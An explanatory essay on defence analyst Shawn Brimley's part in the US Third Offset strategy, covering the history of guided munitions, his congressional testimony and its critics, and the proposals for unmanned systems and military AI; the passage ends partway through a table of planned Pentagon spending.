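# Shawn Brimley and the Third Offset Strategy: His Case, Its Critics and Its Legacy

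## Shawn Brimley and the origins of the Third Offset

In 2014 the United States Department of Defense announced the Third Offset, an effort to regain a technological lead over the armed forces of China and Russia. Shawn Brimley (1977–2018), a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was one of its main advocates outside the government. In January 2014 he and Robert Work published a paper that anticipated much of the effort. Work later led the effort as deputy secretary of defense, while Brimley argued for it before Congress and in print.

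An offset strategy is a plan to cancel an opponent's military advantage, such as larger numbers, by building a different advantage. The Third Offset is called the third because it followed two such plans from the Cold War, one built on nuclear weapons and the other on guided weapons.

Brimley, a Canadian who had served five years in his country's army, started in defense policy in the mid-2000s as a research assistant to Michèle Flournoy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. When Flournoy and Kurt Campbell founded CNAS in 2007, he was the first person they hired, as she recalls in CNAS's *In Celebration of the Mind & Ideas of Shawn Brimley*, a volume of tributes by his colleagues. He joined the Obama administration in February 2009 and until 2011 was special adviser to Flournoy, by then under secretary of defense for policy. During that time he worked on the 2010 Quadrennial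 Defense Review, the Pentagon's main public strategy document. He was then director for strategic planning on the National Security Council staff until October 2012.

The 2010 review already dealt with anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), the use of missiles, sensors and other systems to keep an opponent's forces out of a region or make it dangerous for them to operate there. Kathleen Hicks and Sam Brannen, who worked on the review with Brimley, write in the CNAS volume that this work foreshadowed his later interest in the Third Offset. Brimley returned to CNAS in late 2012 as executive vice president and director of studies, and stayed until shortly before his death in January 2018.

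### The two Cold War offsets

Most unguided weapons miss, and their accuracy falls with distance. A commander who needs hits therefore has to fire many shots, which takes many guns, aircraft or soldiers in the same place. In *The Third Offset Strategy* (2014), his testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee, Brimley said that unguided warfare therefore had an "inherent bias toward mass". Mass is the number of weapons, vehicles or troops that a force can bring to bear at one point. He treated unguided warfare as a warfighting regime, his and Work's term for the dominant way of fighting in a period. He thought it had lasted from the age of stones and arrows until late in the twentieth century.

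The Second World War produced two solutions to this problem. A nuclear weapon destroys its target even when it misses by a wide margin. A guided munition corrects its course after launch, so its accuracy does not fall with distance. Guided munitions were used in combat before nuclear weapons. In September 1943, German bombers used six radio-controlled glide bombs to sink the Italian battleship *Roma*, an episode Brimley recounts in *While We Can* (2015), his longest paper on the Third Offset.

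Nuclear weapons were the basis of the first offset. In the early Cold War, the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union had 175 active divisions and could mobilise another 125 to 145 within a month, against roughly 29 American divisions. Work told Manea (2018), in *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence*, that when President Dwight Eisenhower asked how many infantry divisions it would take to deter an invasion of Western Europe, the answer was about 90. Eisenhower thought that the country could not afford a peacetime army of that size and that voters would not support one. His administration instead gave a much smaller force battlefield nuclear weapons, kept a lead in long-range bombers, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked. The threat became less believable as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew, because an American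 president who answered a tank attack with nuclear weapons could expect nuclear retaliation.

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had matched the United States in nuclear weapons and held, by William Perry's estimate, about a threefold advantage in conventional ones. From 1977 to 1981 Perry was the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, serving under Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's secretary of defense. The two men backed four kinds of technology: guided munitions, new surveillance systems, stealth aircraft, and satellites for navigation and communications. The surveillance systems and satellites belonged to what Brimley and Work call a battle network, the sensors, communications and command posts that find targets and direct weapons at them. (Work's own usage is wider and takes in the weapons themselves, along with the repair and supply behind them.)

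Work's example of an early battle network is the British air defence of 1940. Radar and human spotters reported incoming bombers, and underground command posts worked out where they were heading and sent fighters to meet them. But the fighters had unguided guns, so the network could only bring them to the right place, where they had to fight at close range. Perry's project, Assault Breaker, joined the same kind of network to guided weapons. Airborne sensors would spot Soviet reserves forming up far behind the front, command posts would turn the sightings into targets, and missiles carrying guided anti-tank munitions would strike before the reserves arrived. The Pentagon demonstrated the concept in 1982 and 1983. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the head of the Soviet General Staff, said that such systems could achieve roughly the same effects as tactical nuclear weapons.

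The wider public saw the result in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Brimley, guided weapons made up less than 10 percent of the American munitions used in that war, about 30 percent of those dropped from the air on Serbian forces in 1999, and nearly 65 percent in the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

This history simplifies what happened. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon's joint history office, notes that nobody in the 1950s spoke of a First Offset. A few officials, including Brown, used the word "offset" for the second, but the numbered series came later. NATO also never fought the Soviet army, so the claim that either offset would have won a war in Europe is an inference, although the conclusions of Soviet officers lend it some support in the second case. The Gulf War is weak evidence for the claim because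 Iraq's army was far less capable than the Soviet army Perry had been preparing for.

Both Cold War offsets used an American technological lead to make up for smaller numbers, but in 2014 the lead itself was in doubt. That October, *Technology strategy then and now* (2014), a commentary from Brimley's own think tank, CNAS, questioned whether a third offset was the best approach, since the United States no longer had unique access to new technology.

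### From "Game Changers" to the Pentagon

Brimley published his first paper on the subject, "Game Changers", in September 2013 with Ben FitzGerald and Kelley Sayler. It drew on NeXTech, a series of Pentagon war games about emerging technologies that FitzGerald had led. The three argued that rising powers and the spread of commercial technology were eroding American military dominance, and that the Pentagon's culture and structure hindered a response. They disagreed about what to fix first. Brimley saw the problem as one of defence strategy, involving concepts, force planning and investment. FitzGerald doubted that the department could carry out even the right strategy without deeper changes to itself and the defence industry. FitzGerald and Sayler later wrote in the CNAS volume that the paper's description of the problem had held up but that its recommendations "were not as compelling".

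Work became chief executive of CNAS in 2013, after four years as under secretary of the Navy. CNAS (2014) released his paper with Brimley, *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*, on 22 January 2014. It forecast a new warfighting regime with central roles for unmanned systems, which have no crew aboard, and autonomous systems, which carry out some tasks without human direction at each step. Work and Brimley left the exact year out of the title to avoid "needless debate" over when this would happen.

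Work returned to the Pentagon as deputy secretary on 1 May 2014. In June he and two aides, Greg Grant and Ylli Bajraktari, drew up five lines of effort. The first was to treat China and Russia as competitors, which was not yet the White House's position. The others covered new operational concepts, technical innovation, war games, and decisions about which new capabilities to reveal or hide. In a speech on 5 August, Work warned that the innovations of the late Cold War had "proliferated widely".

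Chuck Hagel, the secretary of defense, made the plan public on 3 September 2014, when he told a defence industry audience in Newport that he had asked Work to develop "a third, game-changing offset strategy". He also announced a Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program to find technologies worth backing, and put Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, in charge of protecting the technological edge. The programme deliberately reused the name of an earlier one. Brimley told Congress that Perry had set up the original in the late 1970s, but Gentile and colleagues trace it to the Pentagon's advanced research agency in the early 1970s, before Perry took office.

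On 15 November Hagel signed a memorandum creating the Defense Innovation Initiative and described it the same day in a speech at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. Brimley testified on 2 December. He supported the effort but warned officials not to choose technologies before defining the military problem. He took this to be how to deter and defeat an opponent with guided-munitions parity, meaning guided weapons and battle networks about as good as America's own.

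Ashton Carter succeeded Hagel in February 2015 and, with Work, pursued a broader innovation agenda that included closer ties with technology companies. Brimley published *While We Can* that December. DRS Technologies, a defence contractor, had paid for working groups that helped him settle the paper's scope. The company's chief executive, the former deputy secretary William Lynn, wrote the foreword with Flournoy.

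By then several names were in use, and Brimley complained that people confused them. The Third Offset was the strategy for restoring a military lead over China and Russia. The Defense Innovation Initiative was the department-wide programme that Hagel set up to pursue that strategy, and it also covered the Pentagon's business practices. The Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx) was an office in Silicon Valley that offered contracts to technology firms.

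The Pentagon caused some of the confusion. For a time the Third Offset's official name was the "Defense Innovation Initiative", and Hagel said he expected the initiative to develop into the Third Offset. Grant told Manea (2025), in *Interview with Greg Grant*, that Work had been wary of giving the effort a brand. Work settled on "offset" because it recalled the last time the department had organised itself against a particular rival. He later said that he might have met less resistance if he had kept Hagel's name.

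### How far the strategy was Brimley's

The strongest claims for Brimley's role come from people who worked with him. FitzGerald and Sayler write that *20YY* "provided the intellectual framework" for Work's main initiatives as deputy secretary, including the Third Offset, and Flournoy credits Brimley with helping to conceive the strategy. Both statements appear in the memorial volume, whose contributors were not trying to divide the credit exactly. Even taken at face value, the first statement credits a paper that Brimley wrote with Work, who then ran the policy.

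Work had also held the main ideas for years. In 2007 and 2008, at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), another Washington think tank, he co-wrote studies arguing for unmanned combat aircraft on carriers. At his Senate confirmation hearing for the Navy post, he said the country was "on the cusp of a revolution in unmanned technologies".

The title *20YY* echoes an older project. Between 1995 and 2000, CSBA and the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal research office under Andrew Marshall, developed a series of war games called "Future Warfare 20XX". The opponent was a large power modelled on a rising China, armed with weapons to keep American ships and aircraft at a distance, and the games made heavy use of partly autonomous vehicles. Grant, too, named these games as a foundation of Work's thinking, together with advice from Perry and Paul Kaminski, who had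 led the development of stealth aircraft. Work credited Kaminski with the term "offset" and the basic idea of a third offset. He had watched a video of a talk in which Kaminski described two times the United States used an "offset strategy" against the Soviet Union. The video went online the day CNAS released *20YY*.

Gentile and colleagues treat Work as the central figure but call him "by no means its sole author". Theirs is the most independent account, although it relies on interviews with the participants, including Work, and wrongly calls Brimley the founding director of studies at CNAS, a post that James Miller held first. They also say that a Defense Science Board study convinced Work that autonomy was important. But that study came out in June 2016, more than two years after *20YY* had described autonomous systems as central to future warfare, so the idea can hardly have begun there.

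Brimley did not claim the strategy as his own. In *While We Can* he acknowledged a "great intellectual debt" to Work, though he noted that he had not consulted Work on the paper. He also drew on CSBA authors for his history of guided weapons, and he credited his colleague Paul Scharre with the idea that a guided munition is already a simple robot. On this evidence, he co-wrote the founding paper and then became the strategy's chief interpreter outside the Pentagon, but most of the underlying ideas predated his involvement.

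Robert Martinage, who had co-written the report on the lessons of the 20XX games, also made the case from outside government in CSBA's *Toward a Third Offset Strategy* (2014). He presented the study on 8 December, six days after Brimley's testimony, at an event with Randy Forbes, who had chaired Brimley's hearing. Martinage wanted the United States to counter A2/AD with its existing strengths in unmanned systems and automation, long-range and stealthy aircraft, undersea warfare, and the engineering of complex systems. A year later, Brimley thanked him in *While We Can* as one of its reviewers.

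## The case that the United States was losing its military edge

Brimley made his case for a new offset several times between October 2014 and December 2015. Brimley (2014), in *Offset Strategies & Warfighting Regimes*, gave the first version, an article for the website War on the Rocks. He reused most of it in his House testimony that December and added evidence a year later in *While We Can*. The argument runs as follows:

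1. The United States projects military power across oceans, and it needs better technology than its opponents to do so.
2. Since the Cold War, its technological lead has rested on a near-monopoly of guided munitions and the battle networks that direct them.
3. Other countries, and some armed groups, now have these weapons too.
4. Opponents who can hit back accurately are harder to deter.
5. The United States therefore needs a new advantage, a third offset.

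DRS Technologies, which had a commercial interest in Pentagon spending, helped fund the groundwork for *While We Can*. Brimley disclosed the funding and wrote that the views were his alone. Nothing in the paper indicates that the company influenced his conclusions.

### Why the United States would need an edge

In the October article Brimley treated the need for superior technology as obvious. In December he gave the House subcommittee a reason for it. He said American forces must cross oceans and then fight in every kind of terrain, which no other country needs to do to protect its interests. In 2015 he added that presidents are reluctant to send troops into a war without a clear advantage in quality.

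Christopher Preble of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejected the goal itself. He testified alongside Brimley on 29 October 2015 at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, the transcript of which was published as *Alternative Approaches to Defense Strategy and Force Structure* (2016). Preble described American policy as "primacy", meaning that the United States keeps forces abroad to stop threats before they develop. He thought this was expensive and encouraged allies to neglect their own defences. He preferred restraint, under which allies would deal with threats near them and the US Navy would stay mostly at home, ready to deploy if those allies failed.

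Preble and Brimley also drew opposite conclusions from the spread of guided weapons. Brimley told the House that these weapons favour the attacker, because long-range precision strikes are very hard to stop. Preble expected an era of "defensive dominance", in which it would be too risky to send expensive ships and aircraft into another country's region. The two claims are compatible. If missiles are hard to intercept, whoever fires first can destroy bases and ships, but a country can also use the same missiles to keep a foreign fleet away from its coast. A navy that has to approach that coast is therefore at a disadvantage against one that only has to guard it.

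The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the United States should defend. Brimley did not respond to Preble's point at the hearing. In *While We Can*, he wrote that American alliances keep critical regions stable and would lose credibility if the United States lost its military edge. Preble warned against shrinking the armed forces before reducing what the country asked of them. His argument did not refute Brimley's first premise as long as Washington kept its commitments.

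At the December 2014 hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *The Role of Maritime and Air Power in DoD's Third Offset Strategy* (2015), David Ochmanek of the RAND Corporation suggested a way to partly avoid the choice. The United States could help its allies build smaller A2/AD defences, so that an invader would face guided missiles before any American forces arrived. Ochmanek did not think allied defences could replace American forces, but he said analysis suggested they had a lot of unused potential.

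### The end of the near-monopoly

Brimley thought that stealth, satellites and computer networks had mattered mainly because they helped American forces use guided munitions. His figures for the growing guided share of American munitions between 1991 and 2003 measure how much the United States relied on these weapons, but not how many its rivals had. The figures are also not directly comparable, because the one for 1999 covers only weapons dropped from aircraft. Brimley noted that guided weapons had played an important part in Vietnam and in the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours. They were first used across a whole theatre of war, with a battle network to support them, in 1991.

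To show that others had caught up, Brimley began with China. In March 1996 China held live-fire exercises and missile tests off Taiwan, and the United States responded by sending two aircraft carrier groups towards the strait. The risk was fairly low because China's air and naval forces were weak. By 2015 China had modern air defences and guided anti-ship missiles, including a ballistic missile that it paraded through Beijing that September. Brimley believed that these weapons partly explained why Washington had reacted so cautiously to China's island-building in the South China Sea.

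The missiles were real, but it is harder to establish how they affected American decisions. At the Senate hearing, Thomas Donnelly of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, gave a different explanation for the same events. He said China was pushing hardest in Southeast Asia, where American forces were most absent, and was much more careful around Japan. He suggested that China might not have turned the reefs into airfields if the US Navy had stayed in the area over the previous two decades. In his view, the problem was that the United States had too few forces in the region, which better technology would not solve.

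Brimley's second case was Russia. In Crimea, eastern Ukraine and Syria it had quickly set up radars and anti-aircraft missiles, creating what NATO's commander, General Philip Breedlove, called "anti-access bubbles". These gave Russian troops the freedom to take territory in Crimea, and they protected Russia's partners in Syria and eastern Ukraine and discouraged other countries from intervening there. In 2015 Russian ships in the Caspian Sea also fired cruise missiles at targets in Syria, a kind of attack that Brimley said only the United States had been able to make before. The strikes proved that Russia had such missiles, but not that it could keep up a campaign of them against a well-armed opponent.

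Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, showed that a force without a state could also use guided weapons. In its 2006 war with Israel it had advanced anti-tank missiles, anti-ship missiles and drones, along with thousands of long-range rockets. Brimley quoted Work as saying that the battle networks directing these weapons were very simple but very effective. Brimley expected infantry weapons to become guided too. Companies were already developing small guided missiles that a soldier could fire more than two kilometres from a grenade launcher. He thought American or allied troops would get such weapons first, but that they would spread quickly because many of them drew on commercial products. Soldiers would then find it much harder to shelter behind hills and buildings.

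Critics doubted that wars against well-armed states were the right thing to prepare for. Dakota Wood of the Heritage Foundation, another conservative think tank, told the senators that irregular fighters with improvised weapons had repeatedly frustrated American forces despite their technology. Andrew Krepinevich, the president of CSBA, said the Pentagon had spent over $40 billion on mine-resistant vehicles and another $20 billion on an office for countering roadside bombs. At the House hearing a year earlier, Andrew Hunter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had warned against designing an offset for only one end of the range of possible wars. He did not think anyone knew where the next one would be.

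Brimley had two answers. Irregular forces were themselves acquiring guided weapons, as Hezbollah had, so preparing for these weapons would be useful in both kinds of war. He also thought planners could reasonably concentrate on China, because the technologies it used would soon reach others. He called China the "pacing threat" because it was making the most progress. These answers address the weapons used in irregular war better than its politics. Preble told the senators that success against an insurgency depends largely on things that outside forces cannot control.

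### Parity and deterrence

Brimley's central worry was guided-munitions parity. When only one side has guided weapons, a small force can defeat a much larger one because nearly every shot hits. That advantage disappears once both sides can hit what they can see, and the result depends increasingly on who can fire more munitions at the decisive place. Parity would restore the importance of mass, which both Cold War offsets had been meant to overcome. Brimley thought the United States should avoid a contest of numbers because such contests had historically favored its opponents.

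Two other changes would make parity more dangerous. Accurate long-range weapons let forces start fighting from farther apart, so the battlefield grows. Satellites, drones, commercial imagery and even social media make troops and ships harder to hide. Brimley expected that "finding the enemy will be easier than hiding", and that future wars would be deadlier for everyone in them.

Brimley argued that deterrence since 1991 had depended on opponents believing that American forces would see them first and shoot them first. An opponent who no longer believed this would be more willing to take risks. Parity could also damage crisis stability, because if each side's missiles can destroy the other's missiles and battle network, both have a reason to strike first, before they lose their weapons. He warned that this could happen even if China only thought it was close to parity.

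But he gave no way to measure parity. He wrote variously of "a degree of parity", of temporary parity and of an opponent "approaching" it. He also conceded that the United States had the most capable armed forces in the world and would for the foreseeable future. They could still win the nation's wars, but would lose more lives and spend more money doing so. His claim is therefore best read as a forecast about a narrowing lead, particularly near China's coast. *While We Can* is not evidence that the United States had already fallen behind.

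### The aircraft carrier

The aircraft carrier was Brimley's most detailed example. The Navy designed its large Cold War carriers to launch heavily loaded aircraft from beyond the reach of Soviet defences, and for most of that period their aircraft could strike targets about 1,000 nautical miles away. After the Cold War the United States fought countries that could not threaten a ship offshore, so carriers could sail close to the coast. The Navy came to value the number of flights a ship could launch more than the distance its aircraft could fly. By 2015 the average unrefuelled range of a carrier's aircraft was under 600 nautical miles. Brimley took these figures from a report by Jerry Hendrix, a military historian at CNAS.

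A carrier has to come close enough to a target for its aircraft to get there and back. If the missiles defending that target fly farther than the aircraft, the carrier comes under attack before it can launch a strike. Krepinevich told the senators that some missiles could already outrange the aircraft on American carriers. Brimley argued that unless the Navy restored the lost range of its carrier aircraft, other forces would have to carry out the first strikes of a war, and the purpose of carriers would become unclear.

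The comparison is a little rough, because the 1,000 miles is the distance at which the Cold War aircraft could carry out deep strikes, while the figure of under 600 is an average for all the aircraft aboard, without refuelling. The Navy had also chosen to give up range that an earlier generation of aircraft had, although those aircraft faced older air defences. So part of the lost edge came from American decisions about what to buy, and the Navy could reverse that part without inventing a new kind of warfare.

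At the House hearing, Representative Mike Coffman asked whether the country should still rely so heavily on carriers and keep 11 of them. Brimley replied that "that ship has sailed". The carriers then entering service would last more than 40 years, so the useful question was which aircraft to put on them. This is a good reason to improve the aircraft on ships the Navy already has, but it doesn't justify buying more ships, which was part of Coffman's question.

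Hunter agreed with Brimley about the existing carriers but saw a risk in the remedy. Long-range stealth aircraft are expensive, and an opponent who wants to drive up American costs would welcome the Pentagon buying them. Carriers had been safe in the past because they were hard to find. Hunter thought the cheapest response was to attack the sensors and networks that an opponent would use to find them. If that worked, carriers would have a better chance of staying hidden than Brimley expected.

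Wood was less worried. He expected the United States to develop defences against new missiles, and he noted that major wars come only about once a generation. Between those wars, carriers let a president send aircraft to places without friendly airfields. Krepinevich's position was closer to Brimley's. He wrote that early in a major war, surface ships might have to stay outside the range of enemy missiles and dash inside it briefly to attack. But carriers could still be important, perhaps decisive, if their aircraft flew much farther.

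### Money, numbers and time

Donnelly agreed that other countries had caught up, but he blamed earlier attempts to leap ahead of them. He argued that the Pentagon had skipped a generation of weapons while it waited for better ones, which gave rivals time to close the gap. He called programmes to transform the armed forces or offset new enemy weapons "a strategic disaster". Donnelly wanted a larger force, able to act in Europe, the Middle East and East Asia at once. He would have bought what was already available, including the F-35 fighter despite its problems, and gradually raised defence spending to 4 percent of national income. Wood feared that the Pentagon would end up with a force that had excellent equipment but was too small to keep fighting once it took losses.

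Figures that Senator John McCain gave at the start of the hearing complicate the case for simply spending more. After inflation, the United States was spending almost as much on defence as it had 30 years earlier, but it had 35 percent fewer combat brigades, 53 percent fewer ships and 63 percent fewer combat air squadrons. Part of the explanation was the cost of each service member, which Krepinevich said had risen by more than 50 percent in real terms since 2001.

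Brimley agreed that money and numbers mattered. When McCain asked the witnesses what they would first recommend to the next president, Brimley said to work with Congress on restoring the defence budget. He added that size was important, but that letting the technological edge erode would put American troops in great danger. Martinage, the CSBA analyst who made a parallel case for a third offset, had been firmer at the House hearing. He also wanted a larger budget, but said the Pentagon needed to change what it bought whatever the budget was, and could not afford simply to enlarge its existing force. His argument holds for the carrier, because buying more short-range aircraft would not let the ship attack from farther away.

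Still, an offset costs money. Randy Forbes, who chaired the House hearing, recalled that the technologies of the 1970s reached American forces in useful numbers only after President Ronald Reagan increased defence spending in the early 1980s. Budget cuts also fell heavily on new technology. According to Hunter, Pentagon contract spending on research and development fell by 21 percent in 2013, the first year of automatic cuts, while the whole defence budget fell by 10 percent. Donnelly's demand for money was compatible with Brimley's programme, but they disagreed over whether to spend it on weapons already in production or on new ones that might arrive too late.

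Brimley's own argument partly supported Donnelly on timing. Brimley wrote that every technological edge would be "fleeting", and that planners should assume rivals would match any disruptive new technology within a decade. At the Senate hearing, Angus King cited a chart showing that the United States now took an average of 23 years to bring a new aircraft into service. At that pace, a rival could match an aircraft's technology before the first one was ready. Brimley's argument depended on staying ahead, but he treated how to buy weapons as a separate question and left it out of *While We Can*, which was a large omission. He did suggest that the senators study the special purchasing powers of US Special Operations Command, which let it buy directly from commercial companies.

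### Technology before strategy

Another objection was that an offset is a shopping list and not a strategy. Brimley had anticipated it with his warning to define the military problem before choosing technologies. At the House hearing he divided the problem of an opponent with parity into four tasks:

- stopping guided missiles without spending much more on each defence than the attacker spends on each missile;
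- letting carriers strike from beyond the range of enemy missiles;
- carrying enough munitions for several rounds of fighting;
- keeping American battle networks working under attack.

This is more precise than a call for innovation, but less precise than the problem of the Soviet reserves in Central Europe, which Ochmanek cited as a model. The planners of the 1970s knew who would attack, where, and roughly how. Brimley named China as the most important opponent but did not say what American forces would have to defend. Krepinevich explained to the senators why this omission matters. The United States could try to hold the chain of islands off China's coast, which would require forces stationed there, or blockade China from a distance. The two plans require different forces in different places, and different things from allies, so the Pentagon could agree with all of Brimley's diagnosis and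 still not know what to buy.

Krepinevich also doubted that the Cold War was the right model and compared the situation to the 1920s and 1930s, when several great powers had access to the same advances in aircraft, radio and motor vehicles. The advantage went to the countries that quickly found the best ways to use them. Germany combined tanks, aircraft and radio into a new way of attacking and defeated France, which had not done so, in six weeks. Brimley told the committee that he agreed entirely. In *While We Can* he wrote that plans for using weapons deter opponents as much as the weapons themselves. But if everyone can buy the technology, an advantage in using it may be easier to copy than the nuclear and guided weapons of the earlier offsets.

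Supporters of the Third Offset answered the objection by narrowing their claims. Martinage told the House subcommittee that the offset was not a complete defence strategy and did not address every threat. Its purpose was to restore the ability to project conventional power. Later defenders argued that it was a competitive strategy rather than a military one, meaning a plan for a long peacetime rivalry rather than for winning a war. In such a rivalry, each side tries to make investments that the other will find difficult or expensive to counter. By that standard, the Third Offset did not need a war plan, but it did need some idea of how China and Russia would respond to each new American weapon.

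## Unmanned systems, autonomy and AI as the answer

Brimley's answer to guided-munitions parity was to build large numbers of unmanned systems that the United States could afford to lose. Work and Brimley (2014), in *20YY*, set out the reasoning, which has four steps:

1. Military personnel and crewed weapons are becoming so expensive that the armed forces will shrink.
2. Commercial advances in computing and AI are making unmanned systems cheaper and more autonomous.
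3. When both sides shoot accurately, the side that can fire more weapons has the advantage.
4. Unmanned systems are the most affordable way to get those numbers.

### The cost of crews

Between 2001 and 2012 the cost of each active-duty service member rose by 4.2 percent a year after inflation. Work and Brimley cited a forecast from Todd Harrison's 2013 CSBA study, *Looking Beyond the Fog Bank*. Even if growth slowed to its historical rate of 2.6 percent, personnel costs could take up 46 percent of a flat or falling defence budget by 2021, up from 34 percent in 2012.

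Crewed weapons were also getting more expensive. A ship or aircraft that faces guided missiles needs stealth, longer-range weapons or strong defences, all of which raise its price. The F-22 and F-35 fighters cost much more than the aircraft they replaced. Work and Brimley concluded that the Pentagon could not replace its old weapons one for one.

In 2013 the Pentagon had nearly 11,000 unmanned aircraft, but people on the ground still flew most of them by remote control. Autonomy would reduce the number of people needed. In *Time to Get Ready for War in the Robotic Age*, Brimley and Scharre expected one operator to control several drones, or perhaps a large swarm. Makers of consumer and industrial products were already paying to develop much of the computing, robotics and battery technology that such drones would use.

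Designers add stealth and defences to a crewed aircraft because it has to come back. But a swarm of drones can keep fighting after it loses many of them, so each drone can be simple and expendable.

The claim that drones would be cheap is the weakest part of the paper. Work and Brimley gave no prices, and they conceded that an advanced drone built to operate against strong defences might cost about as much as a crewed aircraft. In that case, they expected the savings to come from training and operations over the drone's lifetime. Long range also adds to the cost, because a drone crossing hundreds of miles of the western Pacific needs more fuel and a larger airframe than one launched close to its target.

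Work and Brimley thought unmanned systems would also help in irregular wars. Even at a low estimate of 2.8 soldiers for every 1,000 residents, a counterinsurgency campaign in a country of 20 million people would need 56,000 troops, which a smaller army would struggle to keep in the field. They suggested mixed units of people and robots, citing a demonstration in which ground and air robots dispersed a simulated crowd. That demonstration is weak evidence of how such units would perform in a long campaign among a real population.

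### Why numbers would matter again

The number of shots a force can fire matters more when its opponent's weapons are equally accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that a small force fires 20 guided shots with 90 percent accuracy and scores 18 hits, while its larger opponent fires 40 shots with 30 percent accuracy and scores 12. If the larger force also reaches 90 percent accuracy, it scores 36 hits, twice as many as the smaller one. The smaller force then needs more shots to catch up, because even perfect accuracy would give it only 20 hits.

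These figures leave out defences, but Work and Brimley thought defending against large salvos was too expensive. A defender might fire two interceptors, costing $10 million to $15 million each, at a single ballistic missile. An attacker with enough cheap weapons could use up the defender's interceptors and then hit the target.

Brimley had also argued that the United States should avoid a contest of numbers. He could hold both views because he wanted to add machines instead of crews. But an opponent can buy cheap machines too, and he does not explain why the United States could buy more of them than China.

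### The weapons Brimley wanted

*While We Can* covered fighting at three distances: an approach of about 1,000 nautical miles to a defended region, operations inside that region, and the last mile of a ground battle. Brimley's proposals between 2014 and 2017 included long-range strike drones, seabed sensors, unmanned submersibles and small drones for infantry squads. He also supported directed-energy weapons, which use lasers or microwaves and can fire many times at a low cost per shot.

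He gave a clear account of his priorities to the Senate Armed Services Committee in December 2016. (The cover of his statement has the date December 2017, but the text calls Donald Trump the president-elect.) Brimley (2016), in *Defense Challenges for the Next Administration*, said that if opponents' guided munitions were becoming as good as America's, the Pentagon should look for an advantage in quantity. He pointed to four examples in its plans:

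- nearly $500 million for a larger stockpile of guided munitions;
- new versions of the SM-6 and Tomahawk missiles that could also attack ships;
- a longer Virginia-class submarine with 40 vertical launch tubes instead of 12;
- an "arsenal plane" that could release hundreds of small drones to confuse or overwhelm an opponent's defences.

Only the last of these depended on unmanned systems. Elsewhere in the statement, Brimley asked for at least 100 of the new B-21 bombers. He also imagined ships and submarines launching hundreds of unmanned submersibles that would travel into defended waters and wait on the seabed near an opponent's ports, but the statement did not mention AI.

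AI had a larger role in his last project, which he and four colleagues worked on in 2017. CNAS published it in March 2018, two months after his death. *Building the Future Force* (Brimley, Hendrix and colleagues, 2018) argued that the side that could stay hidden while finding and hitting the other would win future battles. Because American sensors were already collecting more data than analysts could examine, the report proposed making AI the "backbone" of surveillance, combining images, signals and text to find targets and expose decoys.

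The paper also applied the argument about numbers to satellites. A small satellite could cost as little as $150,000, compared with an average of $200 million for a large one, so the United States could launch thousands and an opponent would have to destroy many more. It acknowledged that the whole network might not be cheaper, because it would need more ground stations and links between satellites.

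For attacks, the report recommended swarms, guided bombs, hypersonic weapons and directed energy. It predicted that microwaves would disable the electronics in air defences and that lasers would destroy drones, but described it as uncertain whether lasers would ever stop ballistic missiles. Its conclusion returned to how to use the weapons, citing Germany's combination of tanks, aircraft and radio, the example Krepinevich had given the senators.

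In these works, AI was one of several technologies that would make Brimley's proposals possible. *20YY* listed it among eleven, in a single paragraph, and predicted that it would remain limited to specific problems in the near future. *Building the Future Force* gave AI the most attention, but nothing in the report shows which of its five authors wrote those passages. Brimley's case relied much more consistently on missiles, range and numbers than on AI.

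### Work's version

Work made AI and autonomy the centre of the official strategy. In a speech at CNAS on 14 December 2015, Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, named five components:

- **Learning machines** would find warning signs in large amounts of data and respond to missiles or cyberattacks faster than people can.
- **Human-machine collaboration** would help people make decisions. The F-35 pilot's helmet, for example, combines data from all around the aircraft in one display.
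- **Assisted human operations** would give troops wearable electronics, displays and perhaps exoskeletons.
- **Human-machine combat teaming** would have crewed and unmanned systems fight together, as the Army's Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone already could.
- **Autonomous weapons**, which Work also called "semi-autonomous", would share data and keep working under cyber and electronic attack.

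A network that learned during a battle would connect all five. Work gave the example of seven missiles attacking a group of ships. One flies high, watches how the ships defend themselves, and reports anything new. A learning machine suggests a response, the commander approves it, and the next seven missiles receive new software before they attack. Work said that many people in the Pentagon doubted they could build and protect such a network.

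In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, delivered in Brussels in April 2016, Work said that AI and autonomy would be the "technological sauce" of the Third Offset. He compared them to the small nuclear weapons of the first offset and the microprocessors of the second. Brookings' *Technology and the third offset foster innovation* describes another occasion, when he said that the most important first step was to put AI and autonomy into the battle network. His confidence came partly from the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. Its members believed AI had reached a turning point, although Work acknowledged that they could not prove it scientifically.

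Brimley moderated the CNAS event, and after Work's speech he said the "essential question" was how American forces would operate once guided munitions had spread everywhere. He asked what this would mean for infantry, and Work admitted that the Pentagon had studied the last mile of a ground battle less than the problem of reaching a defended region. A year later Brimley told the Senate that guided munitions should be the "core issue" behind offset investments. He said some Pentagon analysts disagreed, but did not name them or describe their reasons.

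Like Brimley, Work started from guided-munitions parity, and Brimley praised Work's approach in the same Senate statement. They differed mainly in emphasis. Brimley defined the offset by the military problem, while Work increasingly defined it by the technology he expected to solve the problem.

The Pentagon's spending plan was closer to Brimley's priorities than Work's speeches were. Welby (2016), in *Third Offset Technology Strategy*, told the Senate that the department wanted to invest $18 billion over five years. Stephen Welby, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, divided the money into six categories:

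| Category | Planned spending over five years |
|---|---|
| Weapons and concepts for surface strikes and air combat | More than $3 billion |
| Submarines and other undersea systems | More than $3 billion |
| Human-machine teaming, shared decision-making and groups of cheaper systems | Nearly $3 billion |
| Cyber and electronic warfare, including systems that learn | More than $1.7 billion |
| Defending and dispersing forces and bases | Nearly $500 million |
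| War games, new concepts and demonstrations | More than $500 million |

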